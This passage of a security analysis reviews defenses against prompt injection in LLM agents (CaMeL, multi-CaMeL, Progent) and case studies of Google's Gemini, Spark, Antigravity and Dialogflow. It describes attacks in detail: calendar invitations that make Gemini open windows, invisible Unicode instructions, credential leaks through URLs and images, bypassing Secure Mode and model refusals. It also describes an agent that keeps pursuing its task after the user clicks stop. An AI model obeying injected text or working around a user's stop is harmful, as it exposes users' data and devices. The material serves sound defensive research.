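A rival approach is to design agents so that hostile text can't cause harm, however the model interprets it. Willison (2025) reports in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that eleven researchers from organizations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft proposed designs that deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Their rule is that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any consequential action. Willison contrasts this with Google's paper, which he thinks avoids the issue.

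CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind. Google DeepMind published it in March 2025, two months before Google's paper on agents, and Kern is an author of both. CaMeL builds on Willison's dual-LLM pattern, with a "privileged" model that controls the tools and a "quarantined" model that reads the untrusted text.

Suppose a user writes, "Forward the latest invoice to our new accountant. Her address is in Maria's last email." In simplified form, CaMeL would produce a program like this:

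```python
invoice = find_latest("invoice")
message = last_email_from("Maria")
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find the accountant's address",
                                message, returns=EmailAddress)
forward_email(invoice, to=address)
```

The system works in five steps:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program in a restricted version of Python.
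2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the invoice and Maria's email and stores them. The privileged model never sees what they contain.
3. The quarantined model reads Maria's email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with the people who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities. The address inherits the tags of Maria's email because it came from there.
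5. Before the forwarding tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. The policy might allow a known address and ask the user about any other.

If Maria's email contains a hidden instruction to send the salary list as well, the list isn't sent, because the program is already written and the quarantined model that reads the email can't add to it. The hidden text could still make that model return the attacker's address. The dual-LLM pattern alone would send the invoice there, but CaMeL can trace the address to an email and first ask the user, who then has to notice that it is wrong.

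Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first mitigation he had seen presented as offering strong guarantees, because it doesn't rely on recognizing attacks. It also improves privacy, since the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, so the company that provides the privileged model never sees the user's email.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Sapien, compared with 84% for an agent without defenses. No attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and also that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

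Later tests found that CaMeL reduced task completion by more than the original tests had. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL's code on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, the system the paper presents, completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and found that turning on its policy checks halved the number it completed. Both papers promote an alternative to CaMeL, and differences in models and set-up probably explain part of the gap from the original 77%. Even so, both found that the reduction can be far more than a few percentage points.

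The losses occur because the privileged model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any. If a web service has moved to a new address, the program calls the old one and fails, whereas an ordinary agent would look up the new one. Xiang and colleagues point out that fixing a bug is harder still, because each failed test determines what to try next. The instruction "Reply where needed" poses the same difficulty. Only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need such changes of plan, so the benchmark probably understates the losses for general assistants.

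The guarantee has gaps too:

- CaMeL doesn't stop hostile text from distorting a summary, which its designers list as outside its goals.
- It can leak through side channels, meaning indirect signs of what a secret contains. In an example like one that Garby and colleagues give, a program starts with a flag marked "rich" and changes it only if the user's balance is low. If the balance is high, the interpreter skips that line and never marks the flag as secret. An email sent only when the flag says "rich" then gives the balance away. An attacker would struggle to exploit this, since the privileged model writes the program from the user's request.
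- Users have to write and maintain the policies, and may tire of approving exceptions.

CaMeL's designers themselves say that prompt injection attacks "are not fully solved".

Researchers have also tested such designs much less severely than they have tested models. Narisetty and colleagues found that most of the reported results came from fixed sets of attacks, the kind of test that had once made the 12 broken defenses look strong. They tried an attack adapted to Progent, a system that checks each tool call against generated rules. Progent reduced the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence that Progent resists adapted attacks, because they used one small model and one style of attack, and their company sells similar security tools. Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to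 27.1%.

### CaMeL in 2026

The most important follow-up concerns agents that give work to other agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, tests three agents that have CaMeL's protection but not its optional policies. The system was asked to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A coordinating agent got the data from a database agent and wrote the messaging agent an instruction that included the summary. The summary contained an instruction that somebody had planted in the database. The messaging agent treated everything the coordinator wrote as its user's request, so its privileged model added a line that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each agent followed its own plan exactly.

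Peters-Gill and colleagues also proved that this weakness is general. If a system has more than one agent and a tool that returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change the plan, provided the agents can pass results along freely. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They tested it with five models and 949 attacks on each:

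| | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the bottom row, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, which complicates the case for design. A well-trained model can now match a secure design on a fixed set of attacks. But only the design gives a reason to expect the same result against untried attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's score as proof of immunity.

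The drop in completed tasks also depends on the model. On a separate benchmark of industrial work, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average. If this trend continues, the strongest objection to CaMeL, that agents complete fewer tasks, will weaken as models get better at planning ahead.

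*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before any tool runs. CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. If a security team forbids disconnecting a computer without approval, a long program might run for an hour under CaMeL before failing at that step. CaMeLoT translates the program into a mathematical model of every path it could take, searches for a path that breaks the rule, and has the privileged model repair the program if it finds one. Because it simplifies loops, it may reject some safe programs.

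*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the approach to agents that work from screenshots. This version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Hostile content could still mislead the agent within its plan. Some advertisements made to look like cookie notices got past one of the extra checks, and altered pixels got past the strongest check.

### The critics

Willison likes Google's rule-based first layer but has trouble seeing why systems that can't provide guarantees are "a worthwhile addition" to it. His doubt is well founded for irreversible actions, where Google agrees that model judgment is inadequate on its own. For other harms, Xiang and colleagues make a good point that people employ human assistants even though they also fall for phishing emails, so a reasonable aim is to make easy attacks fail and successful ones difficult. Model judgment may also be the only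 protection where no rule applies, such as when a model writes a false summary.

Xiang and colleagues accept part of Willison's criticism in their design. They argue that some security decisions need a model, but that the model should see only structured information, such as a proposed change to a plan, and never raw text from a web page. This is stricter than the approach in Google's paper, which lets guard models read hostile text directly.

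Willison also doubted that an agent's permissions could safely change with each request, since an injection might compromise the model that adjusted them. Conseca largely addresses this concern by shielding the policy-writing model from injections.

A reviewer on the Shostack + Friends Blog questioned how much substance the principles have, answering "Agent powers must have limitations" with "Really? Thank you so much!" The heading is obvious enough to deserve the joke. But the reviewer conceded that it might be worth stating, because the designers of MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, seemed not to have said it. The text under the heading also adds a requirement that a product can clearly fail to meet, which is that permissions must change with the user's current request.

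Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, compared 16 security frameworks with a list of threats to multi-agent systems. They first wrote a technical description of such systems and had a generative model propose threats, leaving out those already documented for single models. This produced about 1,700 candidates, which one certified specialist reviewed. They then grouped the risks into 193 items in nine categories and used a three-point scale to score each framework on every item.

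The study's entry for Google, "Google SecAI", scored 44.0%. The highest score, 65.3%, went to the agent guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security advice. If these percentages are average scores out of three, Google's average was about 1.3, below the minimum of 2 that the researchers set. As a group, the 16 frameworks covered unpredictable agent behavior and data leakage least well.

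The ranking is weak evidence for or against combining rules and model judgment. A framework scores points for mentioning a threat, whether or not its remedy works, and the list leaves out many of the single-agent problems that Google's paper is mostly about. Still, the criticism is right that there is a gap. Díaz and colleagues say only that systems with several agents "require careful consideration" and need distinct identities and clear authorization. The experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues shows why that isn't enough, since each of their agents was secure by itself.

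### What other bodies now recommend

Two industry documents from 2026 reach conclusions close to Google's. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found, published the brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* in June, and OpenAI published a guide for companies in August.

| | Google, May 2025 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | OpenAI, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
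| Agent's powers | Match its purpose and the current request | Only what is strictly necessary; permissions that change by task "may be a promising approach" | Only the access and time the task needs |
| Fixed rules | A policy engine outside the model | Limits outside the agent's reasoning that no text can override | Limits as close as possible to the system they protect |
| Model judgment | A second layer, inadequate alone for critical actions | A possible complement; detection alone is not enough | Advisory, and never the only protection where an action must not happen automatically |
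| Approval | A person confirms critical or irreversible actions | A person confirms high-stakes or irreversible actions, though careless clicking may create an illusion of oversight | An independent check before sending funds, changing records or contacting customers |

The agreement among these three sources doesn't amount to three independent findings, because the Forum cites Díaz and colleagues, OpenAI cites SAIF, and neither document reports its own tests. Their agreement does show that major developers no longer present model judgment as sufficient by itself. Tran and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, go further than all three, arguing that fixed enforcement and judgment of context are useful only in combination.

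OpenAI's guide improves on Google's paper in one respect. OpenAI tells companies to assume that anything an agent retrieves is untrusted and to make sure that retrieved content can't authorize a consequential action by itself, whereas Google's checklist has them check whether the agent can tell trusted input from untrusted.

The Forum offers a test for risky agents based on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. One proposal is that no agent should have all three at once. An assistant that reads and answers email has all three, so the Forum suggests weakening one, for example by letting the agent write only to approved recipients.

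OpenAI also asks companies to work out an agent's "maximum completed effect", the worst thing it can do before an independent person or system has to decide. The mailbox assistant could leak every message it can read if it can forward mail freely, but if it can only save drafts, an outsider receives nothing until the user presses "send".

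## Where shipped Gemini products meet the principles and where they fall short

OpenAI asks what the worst thing an agent could do unchecked is. For Google's assistant in early 2025, the well-documented answer was that a stranger could open the windows of a user's home by sending her a calendar invitation. Google has since added defenses to the assistant, but it has also released agents with wider powers, and some of its products follow the three principles better than others.

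### The invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair attacked Gemini in its web app, its mobile app and Google Assistant. In each, a main model plans how to answer a request and passes parts of the work to agents for Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Google Home, which controls lights, boilers and other devices.

The attacker writes instructions into the title of an invitation or the subject line of an email and sends it to the user. Later she asks Gemini something ordinary, such as what meetings she has this week. Gemini fetches her calendar, the attacker's text joins the conversation, and the model may treat it as a request from her. Nassi and colleagues made 14 scenarios work, using only their own accounts and devices, and filmed each one. They grouped the threats into five classes:

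| Class | What the attacker gains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Influence over one conversation | Gemini shows the user spam or a phishing message |
| Permanent memory poisoning | Influence over later conversations too | Planted text comes back in another session |
| Tool misuse | The tools of the agent that read the text | Gemini deletes the user's calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | The tools of a different agent | Gemini opens the windows or turns on the boiler |
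| Automatic app invocation | Other apps on the user's device | Gemini starts a Zoom call that films the user |

Answering a question about meetings requires only permission to read the calendar. Under Díaz and colleagues' second principle, the system would have disabled the home controls until the user asked for something that required them, and the instruction to open a window would have failed. The assistant also fell short of the first principle because it could follow a stranger's instructions as if they came from the user. Google received the researchers' report on February 22, 2025, three months before it published the principles, so it is a little unfair to judge that version of the assistant by them.

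The user would probably notice if an attack opened a window, but she might not notice a deleted meeting until she had missed it.

### How the researchers rated the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They rated each threat's impact on the user's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the highest of the four ratings. For likelihood, they averaged six scores between 0 and 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and counted an average of 2.4 or more as "very likely".

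They rate an opened window as severe, because a burglar could climb in. Here is one plausible way to score its likelihood under their definitions:

| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop or phone is enough |
| Expertise | 3 | The instructions are simple sentences |
| Opportunity | 3 | The attacker can send an invitation at any time |
| Knowledge | 2 | The attacker needs the user's email address |
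| Preparation | 3 | It takes less than a day |
| User's part | 2 | She has to ask about her calendar, which people often do |

The scores add up to 16, an average of 2.67, and the method rates a severe, very likely threat as a "very high" risk. Lowering the expertise score to 2 would reduce the average to 2.5 but leave the rating unchanged.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats high to critical. The ratings reflect how easy and how harmful the attacks are, not how often anyone attempts them. "Very likely" here means only that an attacker would need little skill, time or equipment. The attacks worked on products that the public was using. In its reply, Google called the techniques "theoretical", which is fair only in the sense that the researchers attacked nobody but themselves.

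### What Google changed in the assistant

Google asked for 90 days to prepare its defenses and met the researchers on March 6. On June 26, it sent them a statement listing more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that detect injections. It said it had deployed these to all users before the paper came out. Some resemble defenses Google described publicly that June. Nassi and colleagues say those publicly described defenses were either ineffective or not yet in place during their tests.

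The researchers rescored the threats and concluded that mitigations could reduce the risk to between very low and medium. That seems reasonable for the window threat. A confirmation would let the user refuse, and she would have good reason to be suspicious if Gemini asked about windows when she had asked about meetings.

But Google doesn't mention in its statement removing the assistant's access to home controls during a conversation about the calendar. It added checks and left that access in place. If the classifier misses the invitation and the user taps "yes" out of habit, the window still opens. Google also doesn't specify whether ordinary software or a model decides which actions are sensitive.

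### Gemini Spark, which works while the user is away

The attacks on the assistant worked only after the user asked a question, but the Gemini Spark agent can start work without one. Google extended Spark to paying subscribers in most countries in July 2026. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the expansion left out the European Economic Area, Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Spark runs on Google's servers, and Google says in *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) that it works "even when your laptop is closed or your phone is locked".

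Gemini Spark users can schedule a task for a certain time or in response to an event, and up to 15 tasks can run at once. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a delayed flight, which prompts Spark to notify the user and propose a new itinerary. Outsiders can sometimes cause such events. If Spark learned of the delay from an email, a forged notice could start the task and would also be the first thing Spark read.

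Google describes these approvals:

| Step | Approval |
|---|---|
| Connecting Spark to Chrome on a device | Chrome asks the first time |
| Starting any task that involves browsing | Spark asks each time |
| Sending messages, changing the user's data, buying, submitting web forms | Spark "is designed to ask" |
| Editing shared documents | The user has to review and confirm the edits |
| Entering passwords or payment details | Spark may hand the browser over to the user |

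As written, this comes close to the strict threshold in SAIF's control, which requires approval for any action that alters the user's data. But it is hard to reconcile with how Google advertises Spark. Google's first suggested use is decluttering an inbox by summarizing or archiving newsletters and unsubscribing from lists. Archiving a newsletter changes the user's data, so if Spark applied the rule literally, it would ask before archiving each one, and the user would save little time.

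Suppose she schedules that task for six every morning, and one newsletter contains a hidden instruction to forward an invoice. Spark can forward mail in Gmail, but forwarding counts as sending a message, so Spark should ask for her approval first. Because she is asleep, the invoice should not be sent. This protection is strong if ordinary software asks for approval whenever the agent calls the tool for sending mail, and much weaker if the model decides when to ask.

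Google's help page doesn't settle the point, but it warns that a user who is offline when a schedule runs "may not be able to stop Gemini from completing an unintended action". Google therefore advises users not to schedule tasks they consider sensitive. The advice is sensible, but it makes users responsible for a limit that the second principle assigns to the builder.

### What limits Spark on the web

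Spark can browse in the user's Chrome or in a remote browser on Google's servers. In the user's Chrome, it has access to every site she is signed in to and, with her permission, can use her saved passwords. If she closes her laptop during a task, Spark may switch to the remote browser.

The remote browser should be safer because it starts signed out of the user's accounts and stops when a site asks for a sign-in. But once the user has taken over and signed in, Google saves the cookies for future sessions, which keeps the user signed in. The agent may therefore get into the same site later without stopping, when nobody is watching. Users can delete this data, and Google sometimes deletes it for them.

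Google also restricts Spark to websites and actions relevant to the task, much as Chrome limits its agent. Gemini chooses the sites, and the user can check the plan before browsing starts. This check is important because Spark may share the user's name, contact details, files and preferences with the sites it visits.

### What users can see, stop and undo

Spark does fairly well on the third principle. Each task has a panel that lists the completed, current and planned steps, the files Spark has read or updated, and any schedules. The user can also watch the remote browser and take control of it. The list of files is especially useful, because a user who asked for a news digest could see if the agent had also opened her tax return.

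The agent is not fully under its user's control, because clicking "Stop" in Chrome's side panel ends only the browsing. Gemini then tries to find another way to continue the task, and may open the remote browser or use a different tool. To cancel the whole task, the user has to click a separate "Stop" button in Spark's text box. Even if the help page explains the buttons, a user who sees the agent heading for the wrong website will expect the nearest one to stop it.

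Turning Spark off altogether deletes the data in its remote browser and on the remote computer where it runs code. It only pauses her schedules, though, and Gemini resumes them automatically if she turns Spark back on, so she should check them first in case one of them is the reason she turned it off.

Users reverse a change in Google's office applications by following a link and correcting it by hand, but they can't undo a sent email this way.

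Google openly warns that hidden instructions could make an agent post private information on a public website, send emails to an outside service, or install software that keeps stealing data. It recommends clearing the remote data to protect against such software, but this helps only if the user does it often or suspects an attack.

Google calls the user's active supervision "the most important way to protect against risk" for Spark, as it does for Chrome's agent, and labels Spark an experimental feature in early development. But Spark's main attraction is that it works while its user is asleep and can't supervise it. During that time, protection depends on safeguards that work without the user, and Google has published much less about those than about the buttons users can press.

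### Antigravity at launch

Google released Antigravity, a code editor in which AI agents write programs and run commands, in November 2025, six months after the paper by Díaz and colleagues. A week later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described five weaknesses in it in *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. Google had paid about $2.4 billion to license the code of another editor, Windsurf. Rehberger had reported vulnerabilities in Windsurf in May and found that Antigravity had inherited some of them.

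By default, the model decided whether a command was safe enough to run without asking the developer. A command can delete a folder or install malware, and Díaz and colleagues consider a model's judgment inadequate on its own for critical actions. Google's Gemini CLI already did better, since it asks before running commands unless a rule allows them. Rehberger listed it among the more mature alternatives.

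Each weakness corresponds to a missing safeguard:

| What happened in the demonstration | What was missing |
|---|---|
| The agent read hostile source code, then downloaded and ran a program | A person's approval for commands |
| The model obeyed instructions in invisible characters | A filter that removes such characters |
| The agent used tools from MCP servers without asking | Any way to require approval for those tools |
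| The agent read a file of passwords and keys, then opened a web address that contained them | A limit on the addresses it may open |
| The agent displayed an image whose address contained the same secrets | A check on image addresses |

The models often refused to download and run a stranger's script, and Rehberger needed several tricks to get past the refusals of Gemini 3 and of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Antigravity also offered. He argued that developers can't treat a refusal as a security boundary.

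The invisible characters belong to a range of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Editors don't display them, but models can read them, so a colleague reviewing the code would see nothing wrong. In one demonstration, Rehberger hid the instructions in a ticket, a note in software that tracks programming tasks. When the developer asked the agent to look at the ticket, it took over her computer. He had reported this weakness when Google's chatbot was still called Bard. Ordinary software can find and delete these characters, so this is one of the few parts of the injection problem with an easy, deterministic fix. Attackers could still write their instructions in plain view.

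The image leak is even harder to excuse because Google already had a defense against it. By June 2025, it had described how the Gemini assistant sanitizes links and images and removes suspicious URLs. Five months later, it released Antigravity without an effective version of that defense.

For tools from MCP servers, Rehberger suggested running read-only tools automatically and asking about those labeled as destructive or as reaching the outside world.

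Other researchers found similar problems. In PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*, a developer asks the agent to follow a guide she found online. Hidden text in the guide leads Gemini to start a second agent, which uses a browser to send out her credentials and code.

### Google's position on Antigravity's risks

As the reports came in, Google began listing known problems on a public page. Willison (2025) noted that Google listed data theft and code execution through the browser agent, said it was working on fixes, and made reports of these problems ineligible for rewards. PromptArmor described Google's approach as a disclaimer about existing risks.

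Publishing the list was better than staying silent, and it is normal not to pay for repeat reports of the same problem. But a warning moves the risk to the developer, who may have installed the editor without reading the warning. Willison advised giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. This applies least privilege, but the developer does the work that Díaz and colleagues expect of the agent's builder.

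Antigravity also had a stricter setting called Secure Mode. Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security, one of the two people who reported the Gemini CLI flaw, found a way around it. In a written explanation quoted by CyberScoop, he said of the tool call that escaped the restrictions, "The security boundary that Secure Mode enforces simply never sees this call". The bypass let an attacker run any command on a developer's computer, even when the developer had chosen the safest configuration. Pillar Security reported the flaw on January 6, 2026, and Google patched it on February 28 and paid a bounty.

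As with Gemini CLI in April, the rule was sound but one route to the tools didn't pass through it.

According to Google's guide, later versions of Antigravity isolate each project's settings, so a developer can be strict with a stranger's code and relaxed with her own. Antigravity also gained separate lists of permitted web addresses and commands, and a sandboxed mode that requires review for anything outside the folders she trusts. The launch version lacked real limits like these on the agent's powers.

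Google's limits have also annoyed users. In *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, a thread on Google's developer forum, x43 complained that the agent asked for permission every few seconds even though every setting seemed to allow everything. A reply suggested switching to full access and entering an asterisk, which matches everything, in the lists of allowed web addresses and of commands allowed outside the sandbox. That would remove nearly every limit Google had added. It may be reasonable for x43, who already runs the agent in an isolated environment, but an agent that may open any address can still leak the code it is working on. Other readers may also follow the advice on a computer that holds their passwords.

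### One edit permission and every chatbot in the project

The fourth case is a flaw in Google's Dialogflow CX that didn't involve deceiving a model. Companies use Dialogflow CX to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care, according to Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), published on July 7. Varonis, the security company that found the flaw, published its own account, *Rogue Agent* (2026), the same day.

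In Dialogflow, a developer writes a playbook that guides an agent through a conversation, and the playbook can include blocks of Python code. Google runs this code on its own servers. Every agent in a customer's project that used such blocks shared one environment there, and the code could alter the environment's own files. An attack could go like this:

1. Somebody with permission to edit a single agent's playbook adds a block of code to it.
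2. The block replaces the program that runs all the code blocks in the project.
3. Whenever a customer writes to any of those agents, the replaced program runs too. It can copy the conversation to an outside server, or make the chatbot ask the customer to sign in again and steal her password.
4. The attacker restores the original playbook. The console looks normal, but the replaced program keeps running.

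The attacker could be a dishonest employee or someone who had stolen an employee's account. The Hacker News (2026) contrasted the flaw with attacks that fool a model, since exploiting it meant abusing an ordinary developer feature. Adversarial training, classifiers and critic models would not have helped, because the attack did not have to get past a model.

The flaw broke all three principles, in ways that Díaz and colleagues hardly discuss. Only people the company has chosen should control an agent, but someone who could edit one chatbot could take control of the others. Google Cloud lets a company restrict permission to edit to a single agent, but this didn't protect the other agents because they shared an environment. That environment could also connect to the internet freely, even when the company had set up a security perimeter to keep its data from leaving. Dialogflow needed a sandbox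 with no network connection, like the one Saboo and Dong used for their refund agent's scripts.

Observability failed at the most important step. Google's logs recorded neither the replacement of the program nor the code the attacker had added to it, and the customer could not see into Google's servers. Varonis recommends looking for unusual playbook updates, particularly by people who rarely make them or from unfamiliar addresses. These updates generally show up only if the customer has turned on data logging.

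Varonis also obtained an access token for one of Google's own service accounts from inside the environment. The account had few privileges, so the immediate danger was small, but customer code should not be able to reach Google's credentials.

### How Google fixed it, and two similar flaws

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, a month after Kotsovinos and Flynn had announced that the three principles were reaching Google's agents. Google issued a first update in April 2026 and completed the fix in June, about seven months after the report. Varonis knows of no attack before the fix, but the method left so little evidence that a careful attacker might have gone unnoticed. Google and Varonis both advise customers to check their past playbook updates.

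Dialogflow had already had a similar problem. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes how people who could edit an agent's webhooks, which connect it to other web services, could gain powers over the whole project. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025. Separately, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that agents deployed on Vertex AI had overly broad default permissions. By compromising one agent, the researchers reached private data in the customer's project and restricted source code in a Google project.

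In all three cases, someone granted a permission that looked narrow but was broad in practice. A company that follows Google's advice to give each agent its own identity still depends on the platform to keep those identities apart. Only Google can test that separation thoroughly, but in these cases outsiders found the gaps.

### What Google pays outsiders to find

Google launched its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, after two years of accepting AI vulnerability reports under a program for abuse of its products. The rules show which failures Google considers worth paying for.

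SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment problems were out of scope. But heise's *AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug* reported that Google does pay for injections that the victim can't see and that change the victim's account. The two reports are consistent if Google pays for an attack's effect on a victim rather than for model misbehavior alone. Google's earlier criteria (Google, 2023) similarly accepted some attacks only if the model's output changed the state of a victim's account or data.

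OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes two of Google's example attacks. In one, an injected prompt makes Google Home unlock a door, and in the other, an injected prompt causes the victim's email to be summarized and sent to the attacker. These examples match SAIF's two risks for agents. The first closely resembles an attack that Nassi and colleagues had carried out earlier that year, in which they opened a window.

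Google pays its highest standard reward, $20,000, for reports of attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search, Gemini Apps or the main Workspace applications. Reports of the same attack on a product in the next tier, such as the coding agent Jules, earn up to $15,000. Reports of sensitive data theft earn up to $15,000 in both tiers and $10,000 in the remaining products. Google can pay up to $30,000 for outstanding reports, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. Google therefore places a higher value on finding rogue actions than leaks in its flagship products, although leaks are often harder to undo.

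The table shows how the rules apply to the kinds of failure in this section. The last two rows are inferences from the categories that SecurityWeek lists.

| Finding | Reward? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An invitation makes Gemini unlock a door | Yes | It is one of Google's own examples |
| Hidden text plants a lasting rule in a victim's assistant | Yes | The program covers persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment |
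| A user persuades Gemini to write something offensive | No | Google wants such reports through the product's feedback button |
| Antigravity's browser agent leaks credentials, as it did at launch | No | Google had listed it as a known issue |
| An attacker runs commands despite Secure Mode | Yes | Google paid a bounty for this |
| Spark sends a confidential report to the wrong Mike | Probably not | There is no attacker |
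| An agent's log leaves out an important action | Probably not | No category covers missing records |

Google sends reports of offensive output to the feedback button because the button also captures the context and the model version, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. The safety teams need both to diagnose the problem and retrain the model.

In the two Antigravity rows, Google paid when someone bypassed a restriction it had promised would hold, but not when an agent with few restrictions did what Google had already warned it might do. This creates a poor incentive, because the less Google promises about a product, the fewer flaws it has to pay for. Google did say it was fixing the known issues, so listing them doesn't mean it had accepted them permanently.

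Some risk may be worth tolerating. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs fixing, from an abuse risk, which is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protections around it. For example, Google can't remove the risk from an assistant that acts on incoming mail without removing the feature. But Antigravity's lack of approvals for MCP tools was avoidable. Other coding tools had such approvals, and Rehberger called the necessary changes relatively simple.

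Of the three principles, the program enforces the second best, because its largest rewards are for actions that an attacker should have had no power to cause. It partly enforces the first, since one category covers leaks of sensitive information without the user's approval, but a failure to ask for confirmation would earn nothing unless an attacker could exploit it. It barely enforces the third. The missing logs made the Dialogflow flaw far more dangerous, but a researcher who had found only the missing logs would have had little basis for claiming a reward.

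Google's payments for AI flaws are modest. It paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers across all its reward programs in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* put AI-related payments at $890,000, of which $350,000 came from the new program. AI therefore made up at most about 5% of the total, compared with $3.7 million for Chrome. At a single event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on AI products and earned over $400,000, or roughly $5,700 a report. That many reports from one event suggests the flaws were not hard for researchers to find.

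AI has since made it easier to send in reports, including bad ones. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* that in October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting product vulnerability reports through its separate program for open-source software. Automated submissions had risen sharply, and Google considered many invalid. If the AI program received a similar surge, Google might have to restrict it too, even though outsiders found all the flaws described here.
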